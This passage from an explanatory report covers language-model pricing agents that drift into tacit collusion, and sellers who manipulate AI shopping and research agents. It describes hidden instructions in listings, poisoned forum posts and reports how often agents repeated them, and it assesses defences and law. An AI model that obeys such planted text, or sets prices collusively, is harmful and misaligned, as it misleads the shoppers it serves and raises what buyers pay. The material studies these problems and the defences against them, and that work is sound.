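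Other differences between agents had mixed effects. When a language model faced a trained Q-learning program, prices never stabilised and ended 2 to 8% above the competitive level. The language model repeatedly tried to hold a steady price, but the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices. When a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 faced the larger version, prices took longer to settle but ended 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as with two identical models.

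### One model can set the price for the rest

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from four developers in a market with four sellers. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest its developer offered, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

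| Who sets the prices | Profit-gain index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

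The GPT row shows why a low index doesn't always mean competition. GPT agents moved their prices a little towards one another's in every round, and in 14 of the 20 runs their prices drifted far above the monopoly price. Four of the all-Gemini runs stayed at 3.00, the price every Gemini agent charged in the first round. At that price the index is about −0.4, because hardly anyone buys.

Starting prices explain much of what happened in the mixed markets. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude mostly stopped changing theirs. Markets with two Gemini agents therefore tended to settle at a higher price. In markets with one seller of each model, Gemini's three competitors pulled the price down before it settled, and half of those runs ended near the competitive level.

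These comparisons are less certain than they look in the table. After Lee corrected for testing seven mixed markets, only the market with one of each model still differed significantly from what its members did alone, and only on one of two tests. The rankings will also change as developers replace these models. The wide gap between models given the same prompt is better established, and it means a seller can start charging collusive prices just by switching model suppliers.

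Lee's data also bear on the dispute over faulty learning. After round 30, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18% of the time. A seller in this market who dropped from the monopoly price to 1.50 would earn 0.34 per round instead of 0.20. If rivals seldom retaliate, fear of punishment is a poor reason not to undercut them. The agents had stopped looking for a better price, and by Calvano's definition those in some of these markets may not have been colluding.

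### The same model can compete or collude

A model's behaviour also depends on the software around it. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to set prices. *Raw-history agents* received every past price, including the rival's, and set a new price each round. *Summary agents* received only a summary of their own results every 25 or 50 rounds. They then assigned a probability to each price on a list, and ordinary software used those probabilities to pick prices until the next update. Summary agents are much cheaper to run because the seller pays for fewer calls to the model.

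The researchers tested both in the market where the cheapest seller wins every sale, as would happen if every buying agent picked the lowest price. Even then, buyers kept only 15% of the total value created by trade when two raw-history agents competed, compared with 95% when two summary agents competed.

To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in Calvano's market. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price rise, and so did summarising the history. When agents had all the features of a summary agent that updates every 50 rounds, prices rose only 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each version had five runs and the results varied widely, so the ranking of these effects is uncertain.

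Hiding a rival's price can also fail to bring prices down to the competitive level. A raw-history agent competed with an agent that updated a list of probabilities every round, in one run where the second agent could see its rival's price and one where it couldn't. When the price was visible, the raw-history agent stayed at the highest price allowed, 0.36, and the second agent matched it or went one step lower. The average price over the last 100 rounds was 0.356, and the second agent took 66% of the profit. When the price was hidden, the second agent learned from its own sales that high prices still worked. The average price was lower, at 0.26, but well above the competitive level, and the second agent took 71% of the profit.

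Sellers may adopt language models for reasons unrelated to collusion. A language-model summary agent competing against four standard learning methods, including UCB, earned 71–72% of all profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. Buyers kept 72–84% of the value in those markets. Prices could rise later, once rivals also have language models and sellers discover the most profitable way to use them.

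### Prompts, fines and new competitors

The wording of a prompt can raise prices, and it might also lower them. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Two patient agents that had charged 57% above the competitive price then charged 29% below it, barely above cost. Garra's warning to DeepSeek-V3.1 also lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level.

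A written ban on collusion worked worse still in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two firms chose how much of each of two products to make, and the market set the prices, which economists call Cournot competition. Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, so that each makes mostly one product. The researchers graded every run by how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. Without any rules, 50.0% of 90 runs reached the most severe grade. With the ban in the prompt, 44.4% still did. When both firms were GPT-5 Mini, collusion was more severe on average with the ban than without it.

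Keppo's instruction worked on what appears to be the same model, so the type of market or the wording must have made the difference. If a ban in the prompt works, it also costs the seller money. The seller writes the prompt, which an outsider would find hard to check.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then tried public rules backed by penalties. A program without a language model monitored the firms' output for signs of collusion and published the consequences in advance. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round and, as a last resort, a suspension. Firms that changed their behaviour could earn credits towards lower fines. The share of severe runs fell to 5.6%, and the average grade improved for all six combinations of models.

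Like the deposits on sellers' claims, the fines have to be larger when detection is less likely. The wristband sellers make $4,600 a month more by colluding, so with a 25% monthly chance of detection, the fine would have to be at least $18,400 to offset that gain. The rules also needed constant enforcement. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or fine.

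The improvement may also overstate the benefit to buyers, because the program penalised the same signs that were used to grade the runs. Specialisation isn't always harmful. In Lin and colleagues' (2024) experiment, which this one copies, the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output, and each firm makes one product for 40 and the other for 50. Competing firms should produce 73.3 units of each product between them, at a price of 63.3. If each firm made only its cheaper product and behaved as a monopolist, the price would be 70. But Lin's firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which put about 85 units of each product on the market and lowered the price to about 57.5. Under the new rules, such firms could look like a cartel even though buyers paid less than under competition.

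Garra tested penalties that depend on the price itself. Each agent's profit fell by the damages it could expect to pay for overcharging, and prices dropped close to the competitive level under both prompts. The idea comes from the economist Joseph Harrington, whose cartel model shows that a fixed fine doesn't change the price the cartel eventually charges, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. Such a penalty depends on what the competitive price would have been, which is known in a simulation but which a court would have to estimate.

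In Garra's experiment, adding a third seller that set its prices at random lowered prices even more. This fits what happened when a language model competed against an erratic Q-learning program, though few businesses would choose to set prices at random.

Training is the least explored remedy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training models on the warnings and fines, so that the models avoid collusion without supervision, but they haven't tested this. Lee's comparison shows that training already affects prices, presumably without anyone intending it to.

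### A law that looks for an agreement

Tacit collusion usually escapes competition law, which focuses on agreements. A petrol station owner who sees a competitor's price across the road may legally decide not to undercut it. Pricing agents that do the same thousands of times a day are no easier to prosecute, though a US Justice Department official quoted by Keppo and colleagues has warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

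Prosecutors have had more success when rivals share a supplier and private data. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and published a proposed settlement in 2026 that restricts the use of competitors' non-public information. Keppo and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because prices fell when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices. But those were the prices the rival had charged its customers. Anyone can read such prices on a shopping site, so a rule about private data wouldn't cover most sellers' agents.

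Recent legislation has a similar gap. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software that two or more businesses use and that relies on competitors' data. The law forbids using such software as part of an agreement or conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others into following its recommendations. Two wristband sellers who independently gave the same language model a history of each other's prices might well be using such software, but without an agreement or coercion they would probably be within the law.

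Investigators may also find nothing suspicious in the agents' instructions. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* argues that language models pose a new difficulty because they work through language instead of shared data. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the prompt that led to near-monopoly profits only told the agent to look after the firm's long-run profit, which most businesses would ask for.

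Bichler and colleagues therefore propose testing the whole pricing system, including the data it receives, how often it updates and which competitors it faces. A model that passes with summarised data might collude when it receives every rival's price. Testers would have to cover many combinations and repeat the tests whenever a developer changed the model.

Banning all pricing algorithms would be simpler, but it would remove their benefits. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarizes the arguments made by supporters of the algorithms. Some evidence suggests that landlords who use such software lower rents faster in a downturn. Some models also predict that better forecasts would tempt cartel members to cheat when they expect high demand.

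Even if the law did cover tacit collusion, a court would have to decide which seller was responsible, and blaming the one that raised prices could mean blaming the one that gained less. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini's high opening price kept prices high across the market. The DeepSeek agents then charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini agents 1.85, and this small difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini only 0.59.

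## Rules and designs that would change what sellers gain

A fine deters a pricing agent only if it costs the seller more than collusion brings in, and the same arithmetic applies to manipulation. Let *p* be the chance that manipulation works and *G* the extra profit if it does. The seller pays a cost *c*. With probability *d* somebody catches it, and it loses *F*. It also gives up *r*, the extra profit that honest content would have earned. Manipulation pays when

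pG > c + dF + r.

Suppose a wristband seller buys the cheapest Chinese package, at 3,600 yuan for three months. A successful campaign brings 1,000 extra sales at a profit of 60 yuan each. With a 30% chance of success and no penalty or reward, the seller gains 14,400 yuan on average. Each row of the table changes only one number.

| What changes | Now | Where the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that manipulation works | 30% | 6% |
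| Cost of manipulation | 3,600 yuan | 18,000 yuan |
| Penalty, if one manipulator in ten is caught | 0 | 144,000 yuan |
| Extra profit from honest content | 0 | 14,400 yuan |

### Making manipulation less likely to work

Developers of buying agents have the most control over *p*. They can separate instructions from data by marking which text comes from the user and which from a web page, and training the model to take orders only from the user. The agent loses little usefulness, because a seller has no honest reason to put orders to the agent in a wristband listing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted fake instructions far better than GPT-4o in Magentic Marketplace, but the two models differ in too many ways to credit this training alone. The training also doesn't protect against a false depth rating, which isn't an instruction. Developers still have a strong reason to do it, since an agent that follows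 instructions from web pages would also let criminals redirect its payments.

Shuffling the options before the model reads them removes the advantage of being listed first, so identical products can expect equal sales wherever the shop placed them. A single shuffle only makes the error random, so some shoppers still get a product because of its place in the list. An agent can compare the products several times in different orders and take the most frequent choice, but this multiplies the computation required. Shuffling also discards any useful information in the original order. An independent developer might accept these drawbacks, but a platform that sells its top places would make them worthless by shuffling.

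Comparing sources helps if they are independent. Martinez describes GRADA, a method that reranks pages by how they relate to one another. It cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80%, with little loss of accuracy. A cut that large would bring the 30% in the example down to 6%, just enough to remove the gain. Smaller cuts may not deter anyone and, as Hu's model showed, can weaken the threat of retaliation between sellers. GRADA would presumably also work less well where one seller has planted most of the pages, as the Chinese bicycle brand did. Simple filters for suspicious words or unnatural phrasing miss some rewrites, and Martinez warns that strict ones may penalise small shops for describing their own products.

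Defences against text planted in forum posts can make an agent less useful. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), a paper from Cornell Tech, tested three open-source agents that search the web and write reports. The researchers added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the search result for one forum or social media page per topic. The agents retrieved that page in 57–76% of runs, and 38–51% of the reports from those runs mentioned the invented name. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports mentioned it. The most resistant agent used only the three passages most relevant to each part of its report, which kept out some of the planted text.

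The researchers then tried blocking user-generated pages, screening sources before use and checking the finished report. None of these stopped the attack without making the results worse for users, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Blocking removes the planted text, but user-generated pages made up 17–23% of what the agents retrieved, and someone who wants to know whether a wristband's strap lasts needs to hear from its owners. Commercial services already differ in how often they cite these pages, which supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's research reports and 0.4% in OpenAI's. The reason for the difference isn't public.

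An agent can also trace its choice to the text that caused it by repeating the comparison with one page removed at a time, which takes five extra runs for five pages. If the agent stops choosing a wristband when a particular buyer's guide is removed, that guide is worth checking. This method fails when several planted pages agree, because removing any one of them changes nothing. Checking the citations that assistants print takes less computation but is unreliable. Martinez summarises a 2023 audit of four AI search services in which only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

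Tracing helps mainly by raising *d*, the chance of catching a manipulator. The developer pays for the extra runs, but much of the benefit goes to other agents that would have read the same page.

### Google's spam rule

On 15 May 2026, Google extended its definition of search spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026) reports that the change applied existing rules, such as those on hidden text and mass-produced pages, to AI answers and added no new ones. Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* describes an earlier, publicized case in which a BBC journalist got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to name the journalist as winner of the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship.

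Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results, and Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find them. A penalized site can also lose its ordinary search visitors, so the penalty hurts established sellers most. In the example, a shop that stands to lose 500,000 yuan would give up the manipulation if it expected a 3% chance of being caught, but a new shop with 20,000 yuan to lose would have to expect a 72% chance. A seller who plants articles on other sites may lose nothing, because the penalty falls on those sites.

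Google released its first spam update under the new wording on 24 June and called it "a normal spam update" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). During another, released on 18 August, 16.7% of the pages that had ranked in the top ten fell out of the top 100, compared with 9.2% in a similar period in July, according to SE Ranking data reported by the marketing agency Adido (2026). The data don't show what those pages had done wrong.

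GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), by a search consultant, describes four of the sites that lost rankings. It notes that penalised sites can also drop out of Google's AI answers, and that recovery usually takes months. All four sites had mass-produced pages, which Google's rules covered long before May. The cases therefore confirm that the penalty reaches AI answers, but they don't show that Google can recognise text written to sway those answers.

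Frequent spam updates also make manipulation more expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, counts four by early October, with the interval between them down to 37 days. At that pace, if every update disabled the seller's method and each replacement cost 3,600 yuan, the seller would spend about 8,800 yuan over three months, still well short of 18,000 yuan.

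Rijo also reports a check of 100 business software searches by Lily Ray, a consultant who works with penalised companies. Some brands had published "best of" lists that ranked themselves first. In 83% of the Google AI answers that cited such a list, the recommendation left out the brand that wrote it. The check did not compare these brands with ones that published no list, so Google may not have penalised anyone. But when Google cites a seller's list and recommends its rivals instead, the seller has paid for a page that promotes them.

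Critics mostly object that the rule is vague. Search Engine Journal points out that nobody outside Google knows how it distinguishes earned mentions from engineered ones, and that Google hasn't said how it will enforce the AI part. Google's guide for website owners says that making a separate page for every way of asking a question, mainly to manipulate AI answers, counts as spam, but it says only that "inauthentic mentions" across the web are less helpful than they might seem. *Google's AI search optimization guide is right about the basics*, from the marketing firm CXL, complains that the guide treats real participation in forums and review sites as if it were manipulation. A cautious wristband maker might stop answering customers' questions on Reddit, which would reduce the amount of honest text available to agents.

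Regulators can also limit the penalty. Google has a separate rule against outside content that exploits a trusted site's reputation, such as casino advertising on a medical site. After talks with the European Commission, Google announced in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that it would not apply its manual penalty to such content in the European Economic Area, as it does elsewhere. It may instead rank the section containing that content on its own merits. A seller there therefore risks losing only the advantage it gained from the host site's reputation.

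Google has good reason to enforce the policy, because its answers become more reliable and sellers who can't get into them for free may buy advertisements. Its competitors benefit too. Search Engine Land quotes Ray's view that a drop in Google's results probably also affects ChatGPT and other assistants that draw on them.

### A rule that rewards facts

Penalties tell a seller what to avoid but don't make honest writing pay. Xu and colleagues tried to do both in their repeated game, in which the platform infers a supplier's method from its edits. Their proposal, called VCR, gives each page a suspicion score and subtracts credit for facts:

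suspicion = match × size of edit − λ × min(cap, credit per fact × number of facts).

*Match* is how closely the page fits the method the platform has inferred, and λ sets the strength of the reward for facts. A fact counts if the old page already supported it and the new one makes it easier to find. Suppose a headphone page scores 0.8 for match and 0.5 for the size of the edit. Multiplying these gives a starting suspicion of 0.4. The new text makes three supported facts easier to find: the eight-hour battery, the sweat resistance and the weight of each earbud. If each fact counts for 0.1, λ is 1 and the cap isn't reached, suspicion falls to 0.1. Phrases like "expert-recommended" and "industry-leading" don't lower it. The platform then puts less suspicious pages earlier in the context window and adds a warning for the model, without removing any page.

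Xu and colleagues ran the game for five rounds against three ordinary defences: a warning with suspicion labels, removal of suspicious pages, and a filter for typical phrases. The first two columns of figures show their results for shopping requests answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the last column is calculated from those two.

| Defence | Visibility that the defence took from rewritten pages | Final visibility, compared with no rewriting | Gain from rewriting before the defence |
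|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.7% | −2.0% | +0.7% |
| Removal | 50.2% | −50.8% | −1.2% |
| Phrase filter | −1.0% | 0.0% | −1.0% |
| VCR | 14.4% | +2.2% | +19.4% |

The researchers rank the defences by the sum of the first two columns. VCR scores 16.6, and no other defence scores above 0.7. VCR also scores highest in all eight other combinations of dataset and model, with an average lead of 12.1 points over the best alternative.

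That score doesn't measure how well a defence works. In the other three simulations, rewriting had gained the supplier almost nothing by the fifth round, so there was almost nothing to take back and the sum had to be near zero. With VCR switched off and the same rewritten pages, the score would have been 0 + 19.4, higher than the 16.6 with VCR on.

It is also doubtful that VCR rewards suppliers. In eight of the nine combinations, they ended up 1.2 to 4.8% less visible under VCR than if nobody had rewritten anything. The researchers treat differences of up to 5 points as no change, but even by that standard a supplier would have done about as well by leaving its page alone.

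Direct measures of quality are better evidence, and they show a small improvement. An AI judge rated the factuality of rewritten shopping pages at 0.820 under VCR, compared with 0.778 to 0.788 under the other defences. The answers scored 0.520 on average, compared with 0.506 to 0.515, a difference users would probably not notice. GPT-4o mini scored the answers and had also counted the facts for the platform.

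When the researchers considered rewarding signs of authority, they found that most of the ones suppliers had added couldn't be verified. They also let the supplier create an outside page to support its invented claims, and many of those claims passed when checked against that page. VCR therefore trusts only the earlier version of the seller's own page. But a lie in that version can earn credit, and a seller gets none for adding a missing battery life, the most useful edit it could make. A page with no earlier version can't earn credit either.

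A platform itself would have to adopt VCR and pay for an extra model call whenever a page changes. Sellers might not gain from it, and the platform would benefit only if users prefer slightly better answers.

### Paying for pages worth reading

Payment could also bring back the independent tests that agents need to check sellers' claims, though deciding whom to pay is difficult. In a model by Wu and colleagues (2026) that Martinez describes, citations and payment together can keep creators investing in their work.

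*MaxShapley* (2025) proposes dividing the money by how much each source contributed to an answer. It builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could arrive. If only one site reports a wristband's battery test, that site gets all the credit for the fact. If three others copy it, each of the four gets a quarter, because only the first to arrive adds the fact. Content farms could therefore collect three-quarters of the payment for a test they never ran, unless the service can identify the original.

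*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) considers a platform that can't tell whether a person or an AI made something, so it links pay to the revenue each item earns. This avoids having to trace contributions. But if shopping advice were paid for this way, a page that sells many wristbands might earn more than one that warns people not to buy them, and a seller's own page could qualify for payment.

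AI services would have to pay publishers, and they gain only if the pages would otherwise disappear. In Peyronnet's model, a single service has reason to keep publishers in business, but when many services compete, each would rather leave that to the others. Publishers can also act for themselves. *MaxShapley* notes that some infrastructure companies now let sites charge AI crawlers for each visit. Charging works best for a site whose tests have no substitute.

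### Advertising and consumer law

Laws can apply even to sellers who have no search ranking to lose. GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, published *Regulating AI Marketing in China* soon after the 15 March 2026 broadcast about the invented Apollo-9 wristband. It reports that most authorities and commentators thought existing law already covered such campaigns. China's Advertising Law bans false claims and requires advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers fabricated transactions and manipulated reputations, and the consumer law gives buyers a right to truthful information.

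Chinese measures from 2023 also require providers of public AI services to assess security and ensure truthful output. This gives developers a reason to look for planted articles even if their users never notice them.

GALA describes an official response that consisted mainly of plans, some of which predated the broadcast. China's annual legislative session in early March had put a general AI law, including liability for developers and platforms, back on the agenda. A state research academy had gathered more than 20 institutions to discuss standards, and one proposal was to evaluate the credibility of GEO services. Another proposal would add clauses on AI data poisoning to the competition law. GALA expected enforcement to follow, because a similar broadcast about digital advertising a decade earlier had led to several years of campaigns and a revised Advertising Law.

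Western consumer law covers some of the same conduct. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-written ones, and company-run review sites that pose as independent. The Apollo-9's invented testimonials would be the kind of conduct it targets. Hidden instructions are harder to cover. The test in European law is whether a practice would mislead the average consumer, and white text on a white page makes no claim to consumers because they can't see it, even though a person whose agent obeys it gets the wrong wristband.

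Regulators also have to prove who paid for an article, which is hard when a vendor publishes it through accounts with no visible link to the client. A rival that has lost sales has more reason to collect that proof than any single shopper does, unless the rival has bought the same package.
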